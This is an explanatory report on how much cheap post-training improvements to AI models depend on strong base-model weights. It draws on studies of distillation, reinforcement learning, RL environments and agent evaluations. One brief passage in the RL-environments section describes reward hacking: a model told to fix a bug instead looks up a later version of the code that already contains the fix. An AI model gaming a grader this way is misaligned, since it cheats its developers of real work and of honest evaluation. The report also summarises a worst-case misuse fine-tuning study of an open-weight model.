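# How far cheap improvements to AI models depend on access to strong base-model weights

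## Base models, weights and the cost of improving them

The AI models behind chatbots and image generators consist mostly of numbers called weights, which set how strongly each of a model's small processing units (its "neurons") influences the next. A large model has billions of weights. During training, an algorithm repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to reduce the model's errors on examples. The trained weights hold what the model has learned about language, pictures or computer code, and anyone with a copy of them and a large enough computer can run the model.

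AI models are trained in stages that differ enormously in cost. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict text or images in general from billions or trillions of examples. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but may not follow instructions well or stick to a task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes pretraining runs that take weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

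Improving a model after pretraining usually takes much less computing power (compute) and more human labour. A developer can fine-tune the base model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, something scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. A developer can also improve a model without changing its weights, by wording the prompt better, connecting the model to a web browser, or adding software that lets it plan and check its work. Here, "enhancement" means any of these methods, from prompting to RL.

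A person or small firm with $1 million cannot pretrain a leading model but can pay for many enhancements to an existing one. Whether the enhanced model is impressive depends on which base models are available to them.

### Four levels of access

Several authors have sorted the ways in which developers let outsiders reach a model. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, laid out six steps from fully closed to fully open, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses seven. These scales are for decisions about release, so they also record whether, for instance, the training data come with the model. For someone who wants to improve a model, four levels carry most of the difference:

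- Holding the weights. The actor has its own copy, through a public release, a leak or some other route, and can run it, retrain it and pass it on.
- Hosted fine-tuning. The developer keeps the weights on its own servers but lets customers train a version on their own examples and then use it.
- A plain API. The user sends inputs through a software connection and receives outputs, but cannot change the weights. A chatbot app gives a narrower version of the same thing.
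- None. The developer keeps the model to itself, or refuses this particular user.

Researchers who study outside testing of AI models draw similar distinctions. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) separates black-box access (queries and outputs only), grey-box access (which adds fine-tuning and some view of the model's internal states) and white-box access (full access to the internals). *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to being able to examine every component as well. Each level includes the one before it, so someone with the weights can do anything an API user can do with the same model, and can also use techniques that require the weights.

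A company that runs an API also has more control over its model than one that publishes the weights. It can watch what users do, limit how often they call the model, and cut them off. Published weights cannot be recalled. Hosting sites can take a file down, which stops casual users, but copies remain on other people's disks. Not everyone who downloads a model can run it, though. Solaiman points out that ordinary consumer hardware is unlikely to support large and powerful models.

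### Measuring an enhancement in compute

Comparing enhancements is awkward because they improve different things, and ten extra points on a maths test are not obviously worth more or less than ten on a general-knowledge quiz. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. The calculation has four steps:

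1. Train a model efficiently with an amount of compute C and measure its score, p.
2. Add the enhancement and measure the new score, p*.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need in order to score p*.
4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

A gain of 5 therefore means that the enhancement did as much for that score as pretraining with five times the compute.

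Rather than running experiments, Davidson and colleagues searched published papers for cases in which a small model with an enhancement beat a larger model without it. They took the ratio of the two models' training compute as a lower bound on the gain. One example is Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model (a parameter is roughly one weight) fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. Pretraining the original model took about 1.5 × 10²² floating-point operations (FLOP), and the fine-tuning took about 10¹⁹, or roughly 0.1% as much. On tests of factual knowledge, maths and dates, Toolformer beat GPT-3, which had used about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. This is about 20 times as much as Toolformer used, so the gain on those tests is at least about 20.

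Where no such pair of models existed, they sometimes assumed that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute and used that line to estimate the gain. One paper, for example, trained a checking model on human judgments of every step in a mathematical solution, where earlier checkers had learned only from final answers. This added about 8 percentage points. In the same paper, 200 times more pretraining compute had added 20 points, so the gain was equivalent to using about 8 times more pretraining compute (200 raised to the power 8/20).

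The study sorts enhancements into five types. The table gives one example of each, with the gain, the one-time cost of any fine-tuning, and the extra compute needed each time someone uses the enhanced model.

| Type | Example | Gain | One-time cost, as a share of pretraining compute | Cost of use, as a multiple of normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | over 20 on facts, maths and dates | about 0.1% | 1 |
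| Prompting | Chain of thought: prompting the model to reason step by step | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 |
| Scaffolding (software around the model) | LATS, an agent program that searches through possible actions | over 10 on a coding benchmark | none | about 80 |
| Solution choice | A checking model picks the best of 100 attempts | over 26 on a maths benchmark | about 0.05% | 200 |
| Data | Minerva: fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 5 on science and engineering, over 67 on harder maths | about 10% | 1 |

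Most of the enhancements reviewed in the study had gains equivalent to more than 5 times the training compute, and many had gains above 20 times. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Epoch AI, a research institute that partnered on the study, published a summary under the same title. Its headline figure, gains worth 5 to 20 times more training compute at under 1% of the cost, holds for only some of the enhancements. The body of the summary gives a wider range, with typical gains of 5 to 30 times and one-time costs that are always under 10% and often under 0.1%. This range in cost matters to a small actor. On a base model that cost $100 million, a Toolformer-style enhancement would need about $100,000 of compute and a Minerva-style one about $10 million.

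The individual numbers are rough, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge. The chain-of-thought gain is inflated because it comes from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had too little training for its size. When they repeated the estimate with data on another family of models, seven of eight datasets gave gains between 1.2 and 2, and the eighth gave a meaningless number because the larger model had scored worse than the smaller one. On one maths benchmark, the straight-line method gives a gain of 1,200,000 for Minerva combined with a vote among many answers. Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausibly high, and there is not enough data to give a model that much pretraining. Published papers also tend to report the tests on which their method does best.

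Many of the gains possible on a small budget are narrow. Toolformer, for example, got no better at translation, even though it had a translation tool. The costs also cover only compute. They leave out the researchers who designed the methods, the attempts that failed, and human labelling. The step-by-step maths checker needed 800,000 human labels, which would take more than 1,100 hours at five seconds each.

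More recent measurements still show gains of this order. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) let Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with downloadable weights, look up relevant passages while it answered questions. Lookup alone improved results about as much as multiplying the pretraining compute by 3.6, and the full set of methods was equivalent to multiplying it by at least 11.

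The study dates from December 2023, before large-scale RL on language models. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, most language models until about September 2024 used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for everything after it. Then reasoning models appeared, which learn through RL to work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the same measure to them and estimated a gain of around 10, with a range from 1 to 100, for what was most likely under 20% more training compute. Part of that gain comes from the longer thinking, which takes extra compute for every question. The gain was still large relative to the added training cost, but that cost was now well above 1%. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* puts the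 RL stage of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about $1 million, a fifth of the cost of pretraining its base model.

### What the base model contributes

Suppose a base model cost $100 million to pretrain, less than a leading system now costs, and the price of compute is constant, so dollars can stand in for compute. An actor who has the weights spends $1 million on an enhancement with a gain of 10. On the tasks the enhancement helps, the enhanced model performs like one that cost $1 billion to pretrain.

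Without the base model, an actor who spends the same $1 million on pretraining gets a model trained with a hundredth of the compute. Enhancing this model costs only another $10,000, or 1% of $1 million, and brings it to the level of a $10 million model. The actor who started with the weights reaches the level of a model that costs a hundred times more.

The enhancement multiplies what each actor starts with by the same factor, so the 100-fold difference between them is just the ratio between their base models. The argument therefore doesn't depend on the size of the gain, which is the least certain number in the study. With a gain of 1.5 instead of 10, the two actors end up with the equivalent of $150 million and about $1.5 million, and the ratio is unchanged.

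If scores rise by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in compute (the straight-line assumption again), a hundredfold gap in compute gives the better base model a lead of two such steps, while the enhancement adds one. The weights still matter more in this example, but only twice as much. An actor with a weak base model and several excellent enhancements could in principle catch up with one who has a strong base model but does not know how to improve it. It is unclear how far enhancements add up on the same task. Davidson and colleagues suspect diminishing returns but did not have the data to check.

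The example also assumes that an enhancement gives the same gain on a small model as on a large one. The evidence leans towards larger models gaining more, which would widen the gap. Small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use the tools, and small models gained little from worked examples in the prompt. In the second set of chain-of-thought data, however, the benefit barely changed on most datasets between models of 52 billion and 175 billion parameters. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that the best scores models reach after post-training rise consistently with pretraining compute. The scores of raw base models are more erratic, and a larger one sometimes does worse than a smaller one. That fits the idea that pretraining sets a ceiling which post-training approaches, although developers with more compute may simply be better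 at post-training too.

Anyone with a copy of the weights can also apply improvements invented later. For this reason, Eli and Joel argue in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a preliminary write-up for the organisation SaferAI, that risk assessments for published, stolen or leaked weights should account for later enhancements. They also concluded that there was too little data to forecast how large those enhancements would be.

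### The binding constraint

An input is the binding constraint on an actor when having more of it would make the actor more capable, and having more of the other inputs without it would help little. A less-resourced actor is a person, group or firm that can spend up to about $1 million on a project. Its binding constraint could be the weights of a strong base model, the skill and data to improve one, or compute. The binding constraint is the one that would raise the actor's capability most if the actor got it for free and the other two stayed the same.

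How a gift of compute compares with a gift of base-model weights depends on the amount of compute. With unlimited free compute, a skilled group could pretrain its own base model, so it would get weights after some delay. The useful comparison is between weights and enough compute to improve and run an existing model.

It also depends on what the actor could already get. Being given a strong model helps an actor only as far as that model is better than the best one the actor can download or reach through an API. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. While that gap stays small, a small actor can already get most of the benefit of strong weights, and may well be limited by skill or hardware instead. If open releases stopped, the same test on the same actor could give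 the opposite result. The multiplication above therefore supports only the claim that weights are necessary, not that they are the scarce input.

How much cheap improvements can achieve also depends on the task. Someone who wants a model to sort invoices may need only a few hundred good examples, but no number of examples will turn a small model into a strong research assistant. The test also differs for a mid-sized organisation, one able to spend between about $1 million and $500 million on models, because towards the top of that range it can consider paying for its own base model.

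## The case that strong weights are the scarce input

Researchers publish most of the methods for improving a model, often with the code and training data. A small group can therefore get the methods for free and afford much of the compute to apply them, but it cannot afford to pretrain a strong base model. If methods spread freely but weights do not, most of the difference between what two small groups can do comes from the weights each has.

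In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) argued that a company can protect its lead by pretraining a better base model, whereas a rival with an equally good one can easily copy the behaviour that fine-tuning adds. The choice among published methods may not matter much either. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared six popular RL algorithms and found that the best and worst differed by only about 1.3 percentage points in first-attempt accuracy on new problems similar to the training ones.

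If this view is right, changing the base model in an experiment while keeping the method fixed should change the result a lot, and changing the method or the fine-tuning data on a fixed base model should change it much less.

### One method, several base models

In early 2023 several groups fine-tuned freely available models on the outputs of OpenAI's models, producing imitations such as Alpaca and Vicuna that seemed nearly as good as the systems they copied. Gudibande and colleagues tested how much of the improvement was real. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA (7 billion and 13 billion) on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens (word fragments) of ChatGPT conversations from the public web.

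Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. On automatic tests of general knowledge, factual recall and coding, the imitation models did no better than their base models, and training on more conversations did not help. They had learned ChatGPT's style. For example, when ChatGPT answered with a list, the base LLaMA model did so 13% of the time and the model with the most imitation data 81%.

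Narrow imitation worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers resembling those in Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, and fine-tuned LLaMA on them. ChatGPT itself scored 31 on the test, and the LLaMA models scored as follows:

| Base model | No imitation data | Broad ChatGPT conversations | 6,000 test-like questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
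| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

With the right data, the smaller model scored 22, ahead of the unmodified larger model's 20. But when both models had the right data, the larger one led by 5 points, up from 3 when neither did. On a narrow task, then, good data can make up for a somewhat weaker base model, but only until someone applies the same data to the stronger one.

These particular models are history, and one of the paper's conclusions has aged badly. Gudibande and colleagues doubted that cheap imitation could pass on much real ability, but they used mostly ordinary chat answers. Training on long worked solutions from a reasoning model has since proved far more effective. DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the reasoning model R1, distilled R1 into several sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight family from Alibaba. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the results on AIME (a difficult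 American school mathematics competition), MATH (a broader set of competition problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions):

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
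| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The distilled models all had the same teacher, R1, yet the smallest scored 44 points lower on AIME than the one with 32 billion parameters. The gap between them on MATH was only about 10 points, and going from 32 billion parameters to 14 billion lowered scores by 3 points or less on every test. So the base model mattered a great deal for hard problems and small models, but not much once the model was big enough for the task.

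The models in the table differ in more than size. According to Yue and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter model started from a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics, which probably helped its maths scores. Epoch AI also warns that distilled models may do well on the benchmarks their makers had in mind and worse elsewhere.

Cleaner evidence comes from chess, where researchers can pretrain many models under controlled conditions. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), Shen, Li and colleagues pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games. They fine-tuned the models with the same recipe, ran RL on chess puzzles, and compared 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. The better a model predicted human moves after pretraining, the better it solved puzzles after a given amount of RL. Models with more pretraining also gained more from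 each tenfold increase in RL compute. Language models with 1 billion parameters, pretrained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text, showed the same pattern.

In these experiments the stronger base model started ahead and its lead grew, so applying the same fixed multiplier to both models would slightly understate the value of good weights. But Shen and colleagues also found that the best split of the total budget shifted towards RL as the budget grew. For their 20-million-parameter model, RL's share rose from 5% to 32%. Once a base model is good enough, more RL can improve it more than the same amount of extra pretraining. These are tiny chess models, so the results may not carry over to frontier systems.

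How strong weights are for a given task depends partly on whether pretraining covered the subject, not only on the model's size. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on 50 billion tokens with a model four times the size trained on the same text, and with a 1-billion-parameter model trained on an extra 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. The larger model started from a higher score but gained little more from RL than the smaller one, while the extra mathematical text raised the RL gain substantially. Someone who holds the weights may therefore be able to strengthen them for a task by continuing the pretraining on text from that field.

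Published weights usually also include a lot of the developer's post-training. Alibaba offers Qwen3-8B as a pretrained model and as a finished reasoning model. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026), the pretrained version improved when fine-tuned on coding data but still ended about 11% behind the finished model, which had not been trained on that data. Fine-tuning the finished model on the same data widened the gap to almost 18%. This strengthens the case for weights as the scarce input, since anyone who downloads the finished model also gets the results of its developer's skill and compute.

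### Small datasets on strong models

The most striking results for this view come from groups that changed a model's behaviour with very little data. LIMA, a 2023 paper, claimed that models learn nearly all of their knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that fine-tuning mostly teaches them which format to answer in, so a small set of good examples should be enough. Nathan Lambert, who has worked on the open OLMoE models, criticised this claim in *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects. He wrote that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially and raise its scores on some chat evaluations, but that this often does not carry over to harder abilities, which is why Meta would not train its own chat models on LIMA's data alone.

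*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to difficult mathematics by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model that already followed instructions, on 817 problems with detailed solutions. Earlier work had used 100,000 examples or more. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 16.5% to 57.1%, compared with 44.6% for OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Its score on MATH rose from 79.4% to 94.8%.

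They then repeated the training on Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model with the same architecture and the same number of parameters. According to Ye and colleagues, the main difference is that the newer model had much better pretraining data, especially in mathematics and code. The same 817 examples gave these scores:

| Model fine-tuned on the 817 examples | AIME 2024 | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-32B-Chat (older) | 10.0% | 60.4% |
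| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (newer) | 57.1% | 94.8% |

Of the results here, this one best fits the view that strong weights are the scarce input. With the same data and model size, the better weights raised the AIME score by 47 points. Some of that gain could come from better post-training, because Ye and colleagues started from the finished chat versions of both models.

The paper's other comparisons support this case less well. Fine-tuning the same Qwen2.5 model on 100,000 examples from NuminaMath, a public dataset, lowered its AIME score to 6.5%, 10 points below its score with no fine-tuning. Changing only the training data therefore moved the score by about 51 points, slightly more than changing the base model did. For the same 500 problems, training on the best-written solutions instead of the weakest raised the AIME score by about 15 points.

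That is a serious problem for the claim that the base model determines the result. A good model can still do poorly when trained on bad data, and choosing good data took skill. Ye and colleagues filtered tens of millions of candidate problems, using several models to remove the ones that were too easy, and then reviewed the solutions by hand. A defender of the weights view can reply that nobody has to repeat this work, because Ye and colleagues published the 817 examples. Some of the solutions also came from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model with downloadable weights, so even the small dataset depended partly on access to a strong model.

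Lambert considers s1, a 2025 paper from another group, closely related to LIMO, but focused on getting more out of a model by letting it think for longer rather than on the claim that small datasets are enough.

### An expert team with a weaker model

If skill were the scarce input, a highly skilled team should be able to bring a decent model level with a better one. OpenAI tried something like this before releasing its open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as capable in biology and cybersecurity as a determined attacker could. They assumed the attacker would have strong technical skills and at least $1 million of computing time, but not the means to train such a model from scratch. For the training, they used the same RL system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning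 models.

The extra training raised gpt-oss's scores on many tests. The model still fell short of o3, a closed OpenAI model, on OpenAI's internal evaluations overall, but it was roughly level with o3 on average across a set of outside tests. Few small groups could match the skill and compute behind this training, so the result suggests that good technique alone does not close the gap to a stronger model.

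This evidence is weaker than it looks. OpenAI had already given gpt-oss extensive RL before the experiment, and Wallace and colleagues did not expect dramatic further gains in general ability. An untouched base model might have had much more room to improve. OpenAI also used the findings in deciding whether to release the model, so it had a stake in the results. The comparison is also out of date, because o3 and gpt-oss are more than a year old and leading closed models have moved far beyond them.

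### Whether post-training only draws out existing ability

Lambert argues that base models matter because post-training mostly draws out and strengthens behaviour they already have. He compares post-training to Formula 1, where a team starts the season with a new chassis and engine and spends the year improving everything around them. His team raised OLMoE's average evaluation score from 35 to 48 by improving the post-training while leaving most of the pretraining unchanged. On this theory, a small actor can make large gains quickly, but the base model limits how large those gains can be.

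Yue and colleagues tested whether RL teaches a model new abilities. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@256 is roughly the share of problems the model can solve at all. If RL taught new abilities, the trained model should still do better than its base model when both get hundreds of attempts.

One study found that in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, RL-trained models did better on the first attempt, but their base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. With 32-billion-parameter models and 128 attempts, the base model solved about 9 percentage points more of one maths benchmark than its RL-trained version. The base model could also solve nearly all the AIME problems that the trained model could. Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' results, so the researchers read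 the reasoning behind answers to the hardest questions. For 24 of the 25 difficult questions that the base model got right, at least one of its solutions was valid.

Unlike the RL-trained models, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 clearly outperformed its base model however many attempts both had. For an actor with fewer resources, this would mean that RL alone can make a base model more reliable, but extending what the model can do takes help from a stronger model.

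Later work on small models found the same pattern. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school-level maths problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a team's account of its own RL work, reports that first-attempt accuracy rose about two points while the share of problems solved in 64 attempts fell about three.

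Even if all this is right, post-training is still important. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts is not much use unless something can pick out the correct answer, so users gain when rare successes become reliable. Yue and colleagues also found that first-attempt accuracy after RL was still more than 40 points below what the base model could reach in 256 attempts. Current methods therefore leave much of the model's ability unused, and a more skilled team might draw it out without better weights.

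Some evidence contradicts the stronger claim that RL cannot take a model beyond its base. In the chess experiments, RL on easy puzzles mostly strengthened moves the model already preferred. On hard puzzles it also brought out correct moves that had been almost absent before, along with some wrong ones. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) analyzes the limit mathematically and finds that RL needs a manageable amount of trial and error as long as the base model has more than a vanishingly small chance of producing the right answer. The barrier is therefore the number of attempts needed to find rare successes.

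In a common form of RL, this barrier arises because the model makes several attempts at a problem and training favours those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, none is above average, and the model learns nothing from that problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to get round this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In each of three rounds, they found problems near the edge of what the model could solve in 256 attempts, fine-tuned it on a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 of them, and then ran RL.

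Across five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the starting model, while plain RL lowered it by 0.5. Of the 538 test problems that the starting models could not solve, 226 became solvable. Another 38 that the starting models could solve became unsolvable, leaving 350 unsolved.

The test set-up behind these numbers may have held the models back, perhaps by limiting the length of their answers, in which case the models already had some of the "new" abilities. One of the five models, which had already learned from a later version of R1, solved none of the 2024 AIME problems on its first attempt, while an older R1 distillation of similar size scores 55.5% on AIME in Epoch AI's table. Qwen3-8B is also a clear exception to the average result for plain RL, which raised its pass@256 on all three tests, from 12.2% to 36.7% on one of them. That is hard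 to square with a fixed ceiling, although the same doubt about the set-up applies.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the dispute has no general answer, because it depends on what the base model can already do. Qu distinguishes three situations:

- The model can already produce full solutions, if rarely. RL makes them more frequent, as Yue and colleagues found.
- The model has mastered each step but almost never puts the steps together. RL can teach the combination, but only if the model sometimes stumbles on it.
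- The model lacks some of the steps. RL has little to work with, and the model needs more training data or a teacher first.

In Qu's tests on three small models with artificial tasks, models that performed every step reliably still failed to improve under RL if they never produced a complete solution. A modest number of worked examples showing the steps combined was enough for RL to start working. This account fits the mixed evidence better than the others here. It also weakens the case for weights as the scarce input in the middle situation, where a small actor with the right examples can add an ability that the base model did not visibly have. The case stays strong in the third situation, where the actor needs a better base model, a stronger teacher or much more training.

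Evidence on larger, current base models is thinner. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new base model, also compares several others on difficult problems without worked examples. Qwen3.5-35B and NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Super-120B occasionally solved them, while GLM-4.5-Air and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did much worse. The comparison does not show how much RL would add to each model. But if Qu and Yue and colleagues are right about RL, Qwen and Nemotron should be much better starting points for it, and a small group could check this by sampling many answers from each model before paying for training.

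## The case that skill, data or compute is the scarce input

Sampling a few hundred answers from a base model takes little compute. Turning the most promising one into a model that people use for real work is much harder, and several people who do this work think it holds most groups back more than access to weights does. Strong weights are free to download. Other analysts think the obstacle is compute, because a developer with a tenth of its rivals' computing power cannot make up the difference with clever methods.

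### The work after the first dataset

Lambert holds that post-training mostly draws out what a base model already has, but describes this as hard work. *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (2026) responds to the claim that Chinese developers owe their progress to copying American models. A developer begins by fine-tuning on examples of good answers, usually with a dataset on the order of a million prompts. Finding the prompts is now often the hardest part, especially prompts that come with a working test environment for use in RL later. Lambert calls this first dataset "the start of a long, strenuous process", after which the developer generates more examples, filters them, and polishes the model's behaviour with a great deal of RL.

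Lambert is talking about general-purpose models in the class of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, two leading Chinese open-weight models, which have to write software, use tools and answer questions on almost anything. LIMO seems to conflict with his claim, because 817 examples were enough for a large jump in competition maths, but Ye and colleagues wanted only one ability and started from a model that Alibaba had already post-trained.

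Some of the know-how is not written down because nobody has worked it out. In *Open models recap*, a 2026 podcast, Lambert and Florian Brand of the AI company Prime Intellect discuss why the strongest available models keep failing to produce the best training examples. The best public set of reasoning examples still comes from an old model, QwQ-32B, and people who replace its answers with those of much stronger models do not get better results. The recipes also go out of date quickly. According to Interconnects, they changed more in the past year than in the three years before it. Developers now often train several specialist models, each with its own fine-tuning and RL, and merge them into one.

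Lambert and Brand conclude that training models people actually use takes a lot of institutional expertise, and that American companies new to open releases are finding this out. One of them, Thinking Machines, released a trillion-parameter model whose scores they call decent but not frontier. Their conclusion is an impression from conversations in the industry, and the effect of expertise is hard to separate from differences in data and compute. Still, it suggests that money and a large base model don't guarantee a good result.

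The expertise does not seem to require long careers. In *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026), Wu, Denain and Ho found that American laboratories asked for 5.5 years of experience on average and Chinese ones for 1.6. Part of the gap comes from counting some postings as requiring no experience, and among postings that state a figure, the averages are 5.5 and 3.4 years. Brand describes the Chinese research teams as 200 or 300 people, mostly in their mid-twenties, all working on one model. If that is right, the scarce input is an organisation that has trained several models and has kept what it learned from its mistakes, which is still out of reach for a group spending $1 million.

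### Tasks that a model can learn from

Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra who blogs as Beren, argues that RL is the hard part. In his account, examples copied from a stronger model mainly help a model get started, and the large gains come afterwards, from RL on problems with checkable answers. Even the start doesn't strictly require a stronger model. A developer can sample many answers from its own model, keep the best ones and fine-tune on those. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 using only RL on a base model that had been pretrained and nothing more.

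Three other problems are harder, he argues:

- The tasks must be varied, and the model must not be able to earn a high score without doing the work, a failure known as reward hacking.
- The software that scores the attempts makes mistakes, and the model learns from the mistakes too.
- In a large run, many computers generate attempts while the weights are changing, so some of the attempts come from an out-of-date version of the model and bias the training.

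Developers have to solve these problems themselves, no matter which models they can copy from. Beren works for a company that trains models, so he knows the problems first-hand, but he gives no measurements.

For *An FAQ on reinforcement learning environments*, Barber and Denain (2026) asked 18 people about the same problems, nine on calls and nine in writing. All of them worked at large AI laboratories, newer ones, or startups that sell training tasks. A reinforcement learning (RL) environment is the setting in which a model acts, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, and the actions available to it. A task adds an instruction, such as to build a table of revenue by region, and a grader that checks the result.

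The interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality. In one example, a model that was supposed to fix a bug instead looked up a later version of the code that already contained the fix. Closing such loopholes takes many rounds of checking. Several interviewees also said their main difficulty was producing more tasks without letting quality slip. One founder said that experts are not that hard to find, but that managing them and checking their work is hard. Another thought that domain knowledge and prompting skill mattered more than a machine learning background when writing tasks. Many of these people sell environments, so they have a reason to describe their product as the bottleneck.

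Interviewees mostly quoted prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, and exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as shared ones. A close replica of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. Mechanize, one of the sellers, estimates that a developer then spends about $2,400 on compute for each task during training. At these rates, a small group with $1 million could buy and train on roughly 230 to 380 tasks. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks to train its V3.2 model, according to *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an industry analysis by Kourabi and Patel (2026). The $2,400 estimate is probably for very large models, so a group training a smaller one would pay less.

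Not every task costs money, however. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, which turned public code into tasks automatically. It started from 450,000 code changes, used a language model to work out how to install each program, and kept a change only if it made failing tests pass without breaking others. That left 21,336 tasks, nearly as many as DeepSeek used. Prime Intellect also runs a public hub for environments. A competent small team can therefore get coding tasks, whereas most sellers of other environments supply the laboratories under exclusive contracts. Companies with many users can also train on their users' data. Cursor and Windsurf, which make coding tools, post-train competitive models this way despite having far fewer resources than a large laboratory.

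Tasks are an imperfect substitute for strong weights because a model learns nothing from tasks it always fails. The interviewees therefore wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A stronger base model reaches that rate on harder tasks. If two groups bought the same set of difficult tasks, the one with the weaker model might gain almost nothing from them.

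### Better data inside the base model

Pretraining depends on data as well. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren argued that forecasters credit algorithms with gains that came from better training text. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same design as Meta's much older Llama 2 but performs vastly better. He attributed the difference mostly to larger datasets aimed at the abilities that people test. He called the argument "theoretically just vibes" and proposed testing it by training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute.

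*Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes a small-scale experiment of nearly this kind. It covers model designs from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and datasets from a 2019 collection of about 9 billion tokens from web pages linked on Reddit to a far larger and more carefully filtered one from 2025. On what the article calls a naive reading of the results, better data accounts for most of the progress in pretraining between 2019 and 2024.

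If Beren is right, skill with data matters a great deal to anyone who pretrains a model. But a small group can do without that skill by downloading Qwen3, which already benefits from Alibaba's data work.

### What outsiders could add to GPT-4

In March 2024 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, made a careful early attempt to separate a developer's contribution from an outsider's. It tested several versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, such as building a small web service, repairing a broken server, and answering difficult science questions with a web browser. Each version ran as an agent, inside a scaffold that let it take one action after another.

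With the same simple scaffold, the raw pretrained GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of the tasks, and the version that OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30%. OpenAI's post-training had raised the score by about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 did. METR then gave the agent tools for browsing and editing files, and fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4 on 8,947 human ratings to pick the best of eight possible actions at every step. The final agent succeeded on 38% of the tasks, but the 8-point gain was not statistically significant.

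METR's result supports the view that skill and data are scarce, because the base model stayed the same while the developer's post-training improved it by as much as a new generation of models would. METR, a skilled outsider, worked hard and added little, but it did not have the weights. It could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's hosted service, which offered no RL and probably adjusted only a small set of added weights. The study therefore can't show whether METR was limited by technique or by access.

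Some of the 25-point gap also comes from how METR ran the test. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so that model probably could have done better, and it chose some of the tasks because a GPT-4 agent could already do them. Scaffolds were also easy to get wrong. Two popular public ones, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model.

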